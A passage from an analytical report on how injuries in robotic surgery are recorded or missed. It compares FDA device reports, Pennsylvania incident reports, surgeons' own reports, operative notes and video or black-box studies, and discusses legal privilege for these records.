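Incident reports are harder to classify, because whether they are privileged can depend on the state, the court and how the hospital organizes its paperwork. Under federal guidance from 2016, a record that a hospital prepares to meet an outside legal duty, such as a compulsory device report, is not privileged. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* that a hospital could not withhold reports required by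 state law by placing them in its patient safety system. In 2024 a federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, rejecting the idea that a document must serve only the patient safety organization to be privileged.

State peer review laws usually protect discussions at morbidity and mortality meetings, although their scope varies. Federal courts have often refused to apply these protections in cases under federal law, such as a surgeon's discrimination claim against a hospital. Pennsylvania's reporting statute shields documents that a hospital prepares solely to comply with it. The patient already has the letter about a serious event, but under the statute it is not an admission of liability.

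The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars private parties from using a hospital's or physician's device report as evidence in a civil suit unless whoever made the report knew it was false. This protection does not cover the manufacturer's report, which the FDA publishes. Morgan Lewis expects plaintiffs' lawyers to search these reports more often as AEMS makes them easier to analyse. A patient who sues the manufacturer can also seek its complaint files, its investigation of the instrument and any data the robot logged.

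The legal status of a video of the operation depends on why the hospital records it and how it handles the recording. If the hospital keeps the video as part of the patient's record, the patient can obtain it like any other part. If the hospital records operations only for safety review and handles the recordings through a patient safety organization, it can claim the privilege, although a patient could argue that the privilege does not cover the video because it is an original record of the operation.

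England has no general privilege for hospital incident reports. A claimant can obtain them through the ordinary exchange of documents in a lawsuit, unless the hospital created them mainly to prepare for litigation. Parliament has given stronger protection to material held by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, but that body carries out a small number of national investigations and is unlikely to examine a single stitched tear.

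## What the databases show about surgical robots

Most published counts of injuries and malfunctions in robotic surgery come from the FDA's MAUDE database. Researchers download the reports that name a surgical robot, sort them by type of event, and sometimes divide the total by the number of operations. The count depends on what hospitals tell manufacturers and how manufacturers interpret the reporting rules, so it can rise steeply within a year even if the robots haven't changed.

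### Fourteen years of reports

Keenan and colleagues judge that the most comprehensive data still come from Alemzadeh and colleagues, although that study ends in 2013 and so leaves out every robot launched since. Alemzadeh's team searched 2.9 million MAUDE records for the names of surgical robots and their makers. Because the useful details are in free text, they wrote a program that combined lists of medical terms with rules of grammar, including rules for negation so that a statement that nobody was hurt would not count as an injury. They then checked the output by hand.

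The reports covered 10,624 events. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and the rest were voluntary. Reporters labeled 8,061 events (75.9%) as malfunctions, 1,391 (13.1%) as injuries and 144 (1.4%) as deaths. The other 1,028 were labeled "other" or not labeled.

In 160 reports with a label such as "malfunction" or "other", the text described an injury to the patient. Counting only reports labelled as injuries would have missed about one in ten injuries. These reports probably include minor unintended damage, because a company that decides a small burn is not a serious injury may still have to report the fault that caused it. But the researchers did not grade the injuries by severity.

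They did sort the malfunctions by type. Some reports appear in more than one row of this table.

| Malfunction | Reports | Labelled as injury | Labelled as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moving, switching or failing to work unexpectedly | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
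| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as broken cables and power faults | 5,092 | 55 | 1 |

About 17% of the arcing reports involved an injury, compared with 1% of the reports in the last row. Arcing may be that much more dangerous than a broken cable, but the reports probably over-represent arcs that hurt someone, because a surgeon can hardly overlook a broken cable, while an arc outside the camera's view may go unnoticed unless it leaves a burn.

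Alemzadeh and colleagues also read 410 injury reports from 2000 to 2012 to see what the reporters blamed. A device malfunction was involved in 254 (62%), and the reporters gave no cause in 77. They blamed a mistake by the surgeon or staff in only 29 (7%). That group would include a bowel tear from a grasper that was working properly, and 29 is very few for thirteen years of robotic surgery.

### Comparing the reports with hospitals' own figures

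US surgeons performed about 1,745,000 robotic operations during the study period, and companies reported malfunctions in 0.46% of them. Alemzadeh and colleagues compared this with malfunction rates published by individual hospitals, which ranged from 0.4% to 8.0% and averaged about 3%. If these rates are taken at face value, MAUDE contained about one in six or seven of the malfunctions that hospitals would have recorded.

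That fraction is a rough capture rate, meaning the share of events found by a fuller method that a given reporting system also recorded. It is rough because nobody matched the reports to particular operations, a hospital may count faults too minor for the manufacturer to have to report, and the number of operations is an estimate. For 2004 to 2009, the researchers measured that number from graphs in the manufacturer's investor presentations, and where sources disagreed they took the highest figure so that the reported rate would be a lower bound.

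A more recent hospital series, *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, covers 295 operations with the Senhance robot in Klaipeda and Feldkirch. The teams documented malfunctions in 3.4% of them, close to the older average of 3%. The series supports that average only loosely because it involved a different robot in European hospitals.

The gap is much larger for harm. Reported injuries and deaths amounted to about 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate that Alemzadeh and colleagues found in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%, or 25 times as high. Complication rates include harm unrelated to the robot, which device reports leave out, so the gap does not mean that companies failed to report 24 of every 25 injuries.

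In the first 100 robotic prostate removals at the University of Pittsburgh, the complication rate was 26%, and the surgeons reported no complications during surgery (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2014). The complications included blood clots in the lungs, infections, sluggish bowels and urine leaks. Staff would have had little reason to suspect the robot in most of these cases.

The Senhance series allows a fairer comparison because the surgeons judged whether the robot was responsible for each adverse event. They recorded six events (2%) during or after the operations and judged the robot a probable cause of one, a bladder injury. One in 295 is 0.34%, about four times the MAUDE rate instead of 25 times. One injury is too few for a precise estimate, but it suggests that most of the apparent gap comes from counting events that the surgeons didn't attribute to the robot.

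Neither comparison measures minor unintended damage. A surgeon who stitches a small tear and sees the patient recover normally may leave the tear out of both the database and the hospital's complication figures.

### Court cases without a matching report

Cooper and colleagues (2013) looked for gaps in reporting by starting from events that were already public. They counted 245 MAUDE reports of harm in da Vinci operations between January 2000 and August 2012, 71 of deaths and 174 of non-fatal injuries. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, they also searched the legal databases LexisNexis and PACER for court cases and checked whether each had a corresponding report.

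Reports to the FDA were missing, late or inaccurate in eight identified cases. In five of these, the FDA had received no report, although several were in litigation and had been in the news. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* describes another case, in which a patient was injured and died in 2009. The FDA received a matching report in 2010, two weeks after *The Wall Street Journal* ran a story about the case.

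Intuitive Surgical replied that it could report events only after learning of them. That is a good answer for cases the hospital didn't disclose, but a weaker one for cases in the newspapers, which the company's employees could read. The company also invited the researchers to repeat the exercise for open and laparoscopic surgery, which was reasonable because the eight cases don't show that reporting is worse for robotic surgery than for other surgery.

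The cases prove that MAUDE can lack deaths and serious injuries that are public knowledge, but they don't show how often this happens. Eight failures among ten court cases would be a far higher rate than eight among a thousand. Court cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A lawsuit draws the manufacturer's attention to an injury, which may make the company more likely to report it. But lawsuits often concern disputed harm, which a hospital may not have connected with the robot. Patients rarely sue over a tear that one stitch repaired, so even a search of every court in the country would find little minor damage.

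The study also illustrates how much a count depends on the search. Cooper and colleagues found 174 injuries up to August 2012, whereas Alemzadeh and colleagues had 410 injury reports for a period only five months longer. The two teams' counts of deaths, 71 and 86, were much closer.

### The change in reporting practice in 2012

In September 2012, Intuitive Surgical changed its practice for reporting malfunctions to the FDA, and reports rose sharply. In a statement the following March, Intuitive Surgical (2013) attributed the rise to the new practice and denied that its products were performing worse. The added reports most often described a broken instrument cable, which disables the instrument, so the team replaces it. The company said that none of the added reports involved a reportable injury or death, and that it had found the reporting problem itself and notified the FDA.

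Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated an average of about 550 reported events per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011, compared with about 1,000 in 2013. The FDA received 4,124 malfunction reports in 2013, more than half of the fourteen-year total.

This was an imperfect natural experiment. The robots and the surgeons were much the same before and after September 2012, so a sudden jump in reports suggests that cables had been breaking all along and the company had not been reporting them. But the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013, and publicity encourages people to report. Alemzadeh and colleagues mention both causes. The timing favours the company's explanation, since reports of broken instruments began to climb after the middle of 2012, before most of the publicity. The company had a commercial reason to deny that its instruments were getting worse,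 but in giving this explanation it also admitted that it had not been reporting events it later decided to report.

At the same time, the company moved some events from "other" to "serious injury", which raised the number of injury reports without adding any events. In 2013 the FDA received 938 reports labelled as injuries, two-thirds of the fourteen-year total. But when Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted events by the year they happened, the rate of injuries and deaths had stayed near 83 per 100,000 operations since 2007. Many of the injuries reported in 2013 must therefore have happened in earlier years.

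The FDA cautioned that reports can increase because surgeons use a device more, the manufacturer changes its practice, or recalls, lawsuits and news coverage make people more aware of it. Medtech Insight's *FDA Investigates Adverse Events Reported With Da Vinci Robot* reports that the agency still surveyed surgeons through MedSun, its network of hospitals, because reports had risen. Only eleven surgeons responded. They thought the robot benefited patients but found its interface hard to learn. Their answers did not help explain the reports.

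### The 2013 warning letter

The FDA also inspected Intuitive Surgical's California site in April and May 2013. FDA's resulting *Warning Letter* (2013) mainly concerns four occasions when the company failed to report on time that it had corrected devices already in use. Manufacturers must tell the agency about such corrections within 10 working days if they are meant to reduce a health risk. Some press accounts instead described the letter as a reprimand for unreported injuries.

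One of these corrections directly concerned burns. In October 2011 the company wrote to hospitals about how to use the scissors tip cover properly and which electrical generators to use with monopolar instruments. The letter followed complaints and device reports about current arcing through damaged covers and injuring patients. The company didn't report the correction to the FDA until April 2013, about 18 months later. The agency had already raised similar failures with the company in 2002 and 2008.

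BioSpace's *FDA*, a news item on the inspection, reports that the company received 134 complaints about tip covers and filed 83 device reports between January 2010 and December 2011. If each report came from a separate complaint, about 62% of the complaints reached the FDA, and the other 51 stayed in the company's files, where researchers who use MAUDE cannot see them. Those 51 may have been below the legal threshold for reporting, so the gap is not evidence of a violation.

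The letter also criticized the company's design records. Surgeons commonly clean electrically powered instruments inside the patient, although the instructions warn against it. The company knew of injuries associated with this practice and had filed 82 device reports on it in two years, but had not documented it as a problem its designs should address. These reports concern how people used the instruments, so injuries without a malfunction can enter MAUDE, at least when an instrument's design or instructions are in question.

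Hollis reports in *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical's Warning on Field Corrections* that the FDA closed the matter on April 25, 2014, after deciding that the company had addressed the violations.

### Lawsuits, summaries and late reports

Around the same time, the FDA made some injuries harder to find. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) revealed that the agency had given the maker of the da Vinci robot an exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, which let the company file one public report and send the details to the FDA in a spreadsheet. One such report covered about 1,400 injuries, some dating back to 2004. The company later filed smaller batches of 99 and 130.

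That single report covered roughly as many injuries as Alemzadeh and colleagues had counted in fourteen years of MAUDE data, but a researcher who took it at face value would have counted one. Homa Alemzadeh told KFF Health News that she had not known of the exemption. The report's total should not be added to her team's count, because allegations in lawsuits are unproven and some of the injuries may already have had their own reports.

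The rules for malfunctions are different, and the quarterly summary programme excludes soft-tissue robots. FDA's *Product Classification* lists the da Vinci's device category as "ineligible", along with a newer category of robot that operates in the torso, but FDA allows summaries for robots that mill the thigh bone in hip replacement. In principle, each malfunction of a da Vinci instrument in the ineligible category needs its own report, while one report on a hip robot can cover many malfunctions.

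Eligibility does not settle the matter, because the FDA has granted exemptions that it has not published. The 2026 *BMJ* study that Kenner describes also found poor information in summary reports across all kinds of device. In 57% of the summaries, the manufacturer used the code for an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", and in 38% it marked the information about the device problem as insufficient. In 11%, the number of events was wrongly given as one.

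By contrast, summaries probably make up a small part of the FDA's recent data on soft-tissue robots. The FDA's *TPLC*, a page that collects the agency's data on each type of device, lists 114,243 reports between 2021 and part of 2026. Only 2,044 of them, less than 2%, have the code for an event with no identified problem, and the number of events is almost the same as the number of reports. However, a few entries could hide many injuries if the company wrongly recorded each entry as a single event.

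Late reports create another gap in the databases. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within the 30-day limit, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries.

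BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports outside the deadline includes about 685,000 with missing or invalid dates. Some of those may have been on time. Reports that were definitely late make up 13.5% of the total, about half the share the headline figure implies. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, and the examples BMJ Group gives are infusion pumps and glucose monitors. An average for all devices is therefore weak evidence about surgical robots. The study also measures delay from when the manufacturer learns of an event, so it can't detect delays by hospitals or events that surgeons don't report.

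There is some evidence that reports about surgical robots are filed late. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a summary of an FDA inspection of Intuitive Surgical in October and November 2025, states that the company failed to submit device reports within the 30-day limit, but does not give the number of late reports. A researcher who downloads the database soon after an event can miss late reports, and a later download of the same period will give a higher count.

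### Reports since 2021

Reports about soft-tissue robots have risen much faster in recent years than they did in 2013. The figures below are from the FDA and cover the da Vinci and some of its competitors.

| Year | Device reports |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,997 |
| 2022 | 5,727 |
| 2023 | 10,898 |
| 2024 | 12,872 |
| 2025 | 49,305 |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 33,444 |

Reports nearly quadrupled in 2025. Da Vinci operations grew 18% that year, according to MedTech Dive, so extra surgery explains only a small part of the rise. The FDA gives no reason on its page. The most frequent device code there is "material split, cut or torn", which appears on 43,315 reports. The FDA received only 31,494 reports of any kind from 2021 to 2024, so at least 11,800 of the reports with that code must date from 2025 or 2026. A change in how the company reports this one common fault could account for much of the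 increase, as a change in reporting broken cables did in 2012, but a real increase in the fault would produce the same figures.

Inspections offer some support for the first explanation. According to Global Key Solutions, a March 2020 inspection found problems with the timeliness and completeness of the company's device reports. Global Key Solutions also says that an August 2021 inspection found the company was failing to identify events it had to report, including some involving cautery hooks, spatulas and staplers. Reports nearly tripled the next year. The company may have started reporting more because inspectors criticized it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

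Harm remains a small part of what companies report. About 77% of the reports since 2021 have the code for no clinical signs or symptoms, and another 18% have the code for insufficient information. Unspecified tissue injury appears on 1,585 reports, bleeding on 1,444 and burns on 214.

*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* (2024) used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 to train a language model to recognize harm. Of these, 2,084 (46%) described harm to the patient, about three times the share of injuries and deaths that Alemzadeh and colleagues found. This proportion depends on how the researchers chose the reports, which are a small selection, since the FDA received more than 18,000 on soft-tissue robots in 2021 to 2023 alone. The higher figure therefore does not mean that the robot became more dangerous. The researchers also used only two categories,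 so a burn that was stitched falls in the same category as a death.

The published counts, which cover different robots and periods, mostly describe equipment failures. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 546 events in 521 reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Of these events, 304 (55.7%) were hardware failures during the operation. Keenan and colleagues mention that most problems in gynaecological reports from 2010 to 2020 were instrument malfunctions, chiefly in accessories.

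### Pennsylvania's reports

The results differ in reports from hospital staff in Pennsylvania, where the reporting law also covers harmless incidents. Deborah Dubeck, an analyst at the state's Patient Safety Authority, searched reports from June 2004 to March 2014 for the words "robot" and "da Vinci". She wrote in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory that 722 events directly involved robotic surgery.

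Of the 722 reported events, 545 (75.5%) were incidents without harm and 177 were serious, including 10 deaths. Unintended cuts and punctures were the largest group of serious events, at 43.5%, or about 77 cases, followed by bleeding at 17.5%. Five of the ten deaths involved a perforated or cut blood vessel or bowel.

Hospitals classed one of the 177 serious events as an equipment problem, 131 as complications, 44 as errors, and one as a skin injury. In MAUDE, 62% of the injury reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues read involved a device malfunction. Both sets of reports mostly concern the same type of robot in roughly the same years. The most likely reason for the difference is that hospitals tell the manufacturer about an injury when they suspect the device, while Pennsylvania's hospitals must report an injury whether or not they suspect the device.

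Part of the difference may come from the forms, since a hospital that picks one category for each event might file a burn from a damaged tip cover under complications. But even if dozens of the 177 events involved such a fault, equipment would still account for a much smaller share than it does in MAUDE.

Pennsylvania's data are incomplete despite the law. The state has about 4% of the US population, and if its surgeons performed the same share of the country's robotic operations, they did roughly 70,000 in this period. On that estimate, hospitals reported about one event of any kind per hundred operations. In the Senhance series, the teams recorded collisions in 7.8% of operations and restricted movement in 25.4%. Many of those would not count as incidents under Pennsylvania's law, but the contrast suggests that staff report few of the small problems they see. Dubeck's search also missed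 any report that did not name the robot, and a nurse describing a stitched tear might have had no reason to name it.

Dubeck did not separate small injuries from large ones. The examples she quotes include a fatal cut to the artery that supplies the lung and a kidney operation followed by repeated bleeding. A tear that needed one stitch could be among the serious events or among the 344 harmless incidents that hospitals classed as complications or errors.

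### Failures, rates and small injuries

Databases of reports are most useful for identifying kinds of failure. A few detailed accounts of current arcing through a tip cover are enough to show that it can happen, even if hundreds of similar events went unreported. Reports and complaints of this kind led Intuitive Surgical to write to hospitals in 2011. Reports can also establish a minimum number of events, if researchers remove duplicates and remember that a report records a suspicion. At least 193 reports up to 2013 linked an injury to arcing or a damaged cover, and the true number is probably higher.

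The causes are less certain because the accounts are short and often incomplete. Alemzadeh and colleagues linked 62% of injuries to malfunctions. They also summarize a review by Manoucheri and colleagues of 50 injuries and deaths in robotic gynaecology, which attributed 14% to technical failure. The samples differ, and a malfunction during an operation may not have caused the patient's injury.

Rates are even harder to establish. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, Intuitive Surgical posted its own analysis of MAUDE in November 2013, which found that the overall adverse event rate, by date of event, had fallen between 2010 and 2013. Alemzadeh and colleagues also used the date of the event but found that reported events per operation peaked in 2013. The company divided by operations worldwide, while the researchers divided by US operations. The company probably also left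 out malfunctions, since its March 2013 statement had treated them separately from adverse events. Counting by date of event also tends to make the latest year look safer than it was, because some reports for that year have not yet arrived.

Comparisons between types of surgery have similar problems. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, against 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. They assumed that under-reporting was about equal in the two groups. They also had no separate count of heart, chest, head and neck operations, so they estimated it by subtracting the other specialties from the total. These assumptions alone can't explain a ninefold difference in deaths, but sicker patients and harder operations may account for it as much as any effect of the robot. Uneven reporting could explain the smaller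 difference in injuries, 91.0 against 71.5 per 100,000.

Minor unintended damage reaches MAUDE when someone suspects the equipment. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite Fuller and colleagues' analysis of 605 da Vinci reports, 24 of which concerned electrosurgical injuries. Only 37.5% of those injuries led to a surgical intervention, so about 15 did not. A small tear from a working grasper has no such route into the database, and the FDA's recent figures are consistent with such tears being missing. Bowel perforation appears on 117 reports since 2021, laceration anywhere in the body on 48 and bowel burn on 28. According to estimates in *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?*, graspers in laparoscopy tear the outer layer of the stomach or bowel about three times as often as they perforate the organ. Some small tears may be among the 1,585 unspecified tissue injuries, but the codes don't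 show how many.

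## Surgeons' reports compared with notes, observers and video

To work out what share of events a database of device reports captures, researchers need a second, fuller record of the same operations, such as the surgeons' operative reports, video, or the notes of an observer in the room. Most such studies concern open or laparoscopic surgery, or hospital care in general, and very few concern robotic surgery.

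### Surgeons' answers after 1,989 operations

Peponis, Baekgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Are surgeons reluctant to accurately report intraoperative adverse events?*, compared what surgeons reported straight after an operation with what they wrote in the patient's record. The study covered all 1,989 abdominal operations at one academic hospital between January and July 2016 and was not specific to robotic surgery. At the end of each operation, the researchers gave the surgeon the Institute of Medicine's definition of an adverse event and asked, through a secure database, whether one had occurred. Blinded reviewers then read all the operative reports for adverse events and graded their severity.

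Surgeons answered after 71.9% of the 1,989 operations and reported an event in 107 of those (7.5%). The reviewers found events in the operative reports of 417 of all 1,989 operations (21.0%). Surgeons therefore recorded events in their operative reports at nearly three times the rate they reported when asked.

The gap was widest for the mildest injuries. The researchers used a scale that team member Haytham Kaafarani had published earlier. It classifies an injury by what the surgeon had to do about it.

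| Class | What the injury required | Share that surgeons reported |
|---|---|---|
| I | No repair | 13.2% |
| II | A repair, with no organ removed and no change to the planned operation | 35.3% |
| III | Removal of tissue or an organ, after which the surgeon completed the planned operation | 36.8% |
| IV | A major change to the planned operation, or abandoning it | 55.6% |

Even in class IV, surgeons left almost half of the injuries unreported. Classes I and II made up 85.8% of the injuries and include nearly everything that counts as minor unintended damage. If the same reporting rates held in robotic surgery, surgeons would report about one in eight of the scrapes they leave alone and about one in three of the tears they stitch, but nobody has tested this.

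These figures do not suggest that surgeons were hiding injuries. A patient who sues can obtain the operative report, so a surgeon with something to hide would leave the injury out of that document first. Most instead described the injury in the operative report but not on the researchers' form. Surgeons were also about as likely to answer the researchers after an operation with an event (69.8%) as after one without (72.5%). Peponis and colleagues suspect that surgeons lacked a clear definition or thought the injuries clinically unimportant.

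Part of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about what counts as an adverse event. A reviewer who reads that the surgeon tore the bowel's outer layer while freeing it from scar tissue may record an adverse event, while the surgeon may regard the tear as an ordinary part of a difficult dissection. A tear that the surgeon leaves out for this reason is still missing from the count of tissue damage.

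The researchers' question was also easier to answer than most hospital forms. Surgeons received it straight after the operation, with a definition, and did not have to remember to start a report. Even so, a hospital relying on the answers alone would have learned of 81 (19%) of the 417 operations with an event in the operative report, because surgeons who did not answer reported nothing. Ordinary incident reports take more effort, so they probably capture an even smaller share of the same injuries.

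### Estimating what both records missed

The operative reports were incomplete too. They did not describe the event in 26 of the 107 operations (24.3%) after which surgeons reported one. Some events must therefore be missing from both records, and their number can be estimated with a standard method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, then make a second catch and check what share is marked.

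The estimate below is a new calculation from figures published by Peponis and colleagues. It counts operations with an event.

- Surgeons answered after about 1,430 operations (71.9% of 1,989).
- They reported an event in 107 of these.
- The operative reports showed an event in about 291 of these (69.8% of 417).
- Both records showed an event in 81 (107 minus 26).

The operative reports contained 81 of the 107 events that surgeons had reported separately, or about 76%. If the 291 events in the operative reports are the same share of all events, the total is about 384 (291 × 107 ÷ 81), or 27% of the 1,430 operations. The two records together cover 317 operations (107 + 291 − 81), so by this estimate about 67 more had an event that appears in neither. Allowing only for chance, the total could be anywhere from roughly 350 to 420.

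The formula assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that an event the surgeon reported on the form is no more likely than any other to be in the operative report. This is almost certainly false, because the same surgeon is usually responsible for both records and a severe injury is more likely than a scrape to be recorded in either.

In an invented example, there are 100 severe injuries and 300 small ones. The form and the operative reports each capture 90% of the severe injuries, but the form captures 10% of the small ones and the operative reports 50%. The form then contains 120 injuries, the operative reports contain 240, and 96 appear in both. The formula gives 120 × 240 ÷ 96, or 300, although the true number is 400. The severe injuries inflate the overlap, which makes both records look more complete than they are, so the formula misses 100 injuries, nearly all of them small.

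For that reason 27% is probably too low. It also leaves out injuries the surgeon never noticed, since these could not appear in either record. The figure could instead be too high if the reviewers counted some bleeding or tearing that was an expected part of the operation, or if some surgeons left an event out of the operative report because they had already reported it on the form. The second seems unlikely, because the operative report is the document other doctors rely on.

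*Appraisal of Intraoperative Adverse Events to Improve Postoperative Care*, in which teams recorded events as they happened, found a similar incidence of 24% in a large group of surgical patients in several countries. That figure includes problems with the anaesthetic, so the rate for surgical injuries alone would be lower. But the teams were recording their own events, so they probably missed some.

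### Operative reports compared with video

Peponis and colleagues treated the operative report as the fuller record, but surgeons write it from memory, sometimes hours later. Video is a better check, and it is available for laparoscopic and robotic operations because the surgeon works from a camera image that the hospital can record.

Researchers in the Netherlands compared the operative report with the video for each of 125 laparoscopic gallbladder removals at seven hospitals (*Operative notes do not reflect reality in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, 2011). The reports described fewer steps than the videos showed. The differences were significant for several safety steps, including whether the surgeon used the camera to watch the ports go in and two of them come out. Watching a port come out is one way to notice bleeding from the abdominal wall.

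The reports were much better at recording an actual injury. The gallbladder was accidentally punctured and spilled bile in 31 patients, and in 29 of them the puncture appeared in both the video and the report. Stones also spilled in 15 patients, and both records showed this in 11.

The Dutch results on gallbladder punctures are the best evidence that surgeons do write down minor damage. A puncture usually matters little because the surgeon is about to remove the gallbladder, but spilled stones can cause an abscess months later, so the next doctor needs to know about them. Surgeons have less reason to record a scrape on the bowel that needs no repair, so the Dutch results may not apply to it.

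Similar studies of robotic surgery have focused on surgical steps, not injuries. In a study of robotic prostate removal, Abhinav Khanna's team found that reports written by software that analyzes video were more accurate than the surgeons' own (American College of Surgeons, *Can Operative Reports Be Enhanced with AI Analysis of Surgical Video?*, 2025). According to *Surgical Storytelling* (Dinerstein, 2025), human reviewers measured accuracy by watching the videos and checking which of ten predefined steps the surgeon had performed. A report failed if it left out a key step, included one that had not happened, or described a meaningfully different technique.

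The surgeons' errors were mostly descriptions of steps they had not performed. The researchers suspected the templates that many surgeons use, which already describe the standard operation. A surgeon who forgets to delete a sentence leaves a false statement in the record. Templates could also cause omissions, because a template for a prostate removal has no sentence about a scraped loop of bowel and the surgeon has to add one. But injuries were not among the ten steps checked, so a report could count as accurate even if it omitted a stitched tear.

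University of Miami's *AI Surgical Agent Cuts Documentation Time and Reproduces Published Research in Minutes* (2026) reports that the university's urology institute, which records robotic operations, found that written operative reports omit about one in five "clinically meaningful" events. The university does not define these events. Its examples of what surgeons frequently leave out are secondary procedures, unusual instruments and variations in anatomy, so injuries may be a small part of the total. The source is an announcement promoting the institute's reporting software.

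### Small injuries on video

Other researchers have counted errors and injuries on video without checking what the surgeon reported. Their studies show how many of these events occur, but not what share of them surgeons report.

The European Association for Endoscopic Surgery (EAES) used this approach to develop a scale for grading events. *EAES classification of intraoperative adverse events in laparoscopic surgery* (Francis and colleagues, 2018) analysed 217 hours of laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer using human reliability analysis, in which a trained reviewer watches the whole video and logs each error, its consequence and the surgeon's response.

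Of the events they found, 60.1% had no consequence, 37.1% needed a minor correction, 2.4% needed a major correction or a change in care after the operation, and 0.1% threatened the patient's life. Among the events with any consequence, about 94% needed only a minor correction, and surgeons were least likely to report events of this kind to Peponis and colleagues.

A larger set of videos gave similar proportions. *Clinical evaluation of intraoperative near misses in laparoscopic rectal cancer surgery* (Curtis, Dennison and colleagues, 2021) reported 1,113 errors in recordings of 175 operations from two randomized trials. Of these, 698 (62.7%) were near misses that caused no damage and needed no correction. There was one major event for every 19.4 near misses, which implies about 36 major events. That leaves roughly 380 minor events, or a little over two per operation.

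*Characterising 'near miss' events in complex laparoscopic surgery through video analysis* (2015) describes injuries in more detail than either of those studies. Bonrath, Gordon and Grantcharov reviewed 78 hours of recordings from 54 routine laparoscopic gastric bypass operations at one university programme in Canada. They identified 66 events in 38 of the operations.

Bleeding and bruising accounted for 39 of the events. There were also seven burns to tissue the surgeon did not mean to heat, six tears in the bowel's outer layer and five short lengths of bowel that lost their blood supply. In 25 operations the surgeon had to treat the damage, such as by stopping bleeding or putting in a stitch, and this took a median of 111 seconds. The most common cause was too much force while grasping or dissecting. Fully trained bariatric surgeons caused 41 of the events, though they also performed most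 of the difficult steps.

Six tears in 54 operations is about 11 per 100. *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?* cites a figure of about 0.6% of patients for laparoscopy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because surgeons handle a great deal of bowel during a gastric bypass, one patient can have more than one tear, and six is a small number. Still, the roughly eighteenfold difference is what one would expect if surgeons usually left such tears out of the records behind the lower figure.

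The surgical teams recognized all 66 events during the operation. The main problem with damage in the camera's view is therefore that people see it and deal with it but don't report it. Video can't show how much damage happens off camera. Bonrath and colleagues warn surgeons against handling bowel off screen because the surgeon can miss an injury there and the recording may not show it.

### The operating room black box

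An operating room black box records the laparoscopic video, footage from room cameras, sound and data from the anaesthetic monitor, and trained analysts review the recording afterwards. Teodor Grantcharov, one of the three researchers on the gastric bypass study, developed the first prototype, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto installed.

*First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020) covers 132 consecutive patients who had planned laparoscopic operations at an academic hospital. Analysts identified a median of 20 errors and 8 events per operation. Half of the operations had between 14 and 36 errors, and half had between 4 and 12 events. The American College of Surgeons gives a total of 3,435 errors, or an average of 26 per operation, which is higher than the median because a minority of operations had very many errors.

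These numbers measure something different from the 7.5% of operations in which surgeons reported an event to Peponis and colleagues. An error in this kind of analysis can be any small departure from the intended movement, such as a grasper that pulls slightly too hard and does no harm. Reporting all 20 would take up much of a surgeon's day. The eight events are closer to what a reporting system might be designed to collect, but they still include far more than the injuries that anyone would expect a surgeon to report.

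Black box studies of other operations have produced much lower counts. Nensi, Palter and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays*, analysed 25 laparoscopic hysterectomies and found 23 errors, mostly incomplete sealing of the uterine arteries that led to unexpected bleeding. They counted only two adverse events, both bladder injuries made by a sharp instrument when the surgeon could not see well enough. Neither injury went through the bladder wall or needed repair.

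These two bladder injuries are examples of minor unintended damage. They would be class I on Kaafarani's scale, and surgeons reported 13.2% of class I events. Nensi and colleagues comment that errors the surgeon corrects often don't appear in the operative record, but they did not compare their recordings with these patients' operative reports.

In urology, Rai, Beland and colleagues (2021) used the black box in 80 minimally invasive operations, mostly on the kidneys and adrenal glands. According to a summary by the company that sells the system, they recorded 138 clinically significant adverse events, ten of them of the highest severity. That is about 1.7 per operation, between the counts for hysterectomies and general surgery. Analysts can also count hazards that haven't yet led to an error, and *System Factors Affecting Patient Safety in the OR* gives a median of 14 of these "safety threats"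 per laparoscopic operation.

The recorded operations may not be typical. Nensi and colleagues identified 37 hysterectomies that met their criteria, but lost three because operating room staff refused to take part and one because the patient refused. Staff and patients raised concerns about privacy and lawsuits. The researchers also acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded. If they take more care, the black box will record fewer errors than occur in ordinary operations.

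Patient refusal is a smaller problem in at least one hospital. Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The OR black box in urology*, asked 316 urology patients in Kiel whether they would let the hospital store video of their operation, and 304 (96.2%) agreed.

### Hospital incident reports

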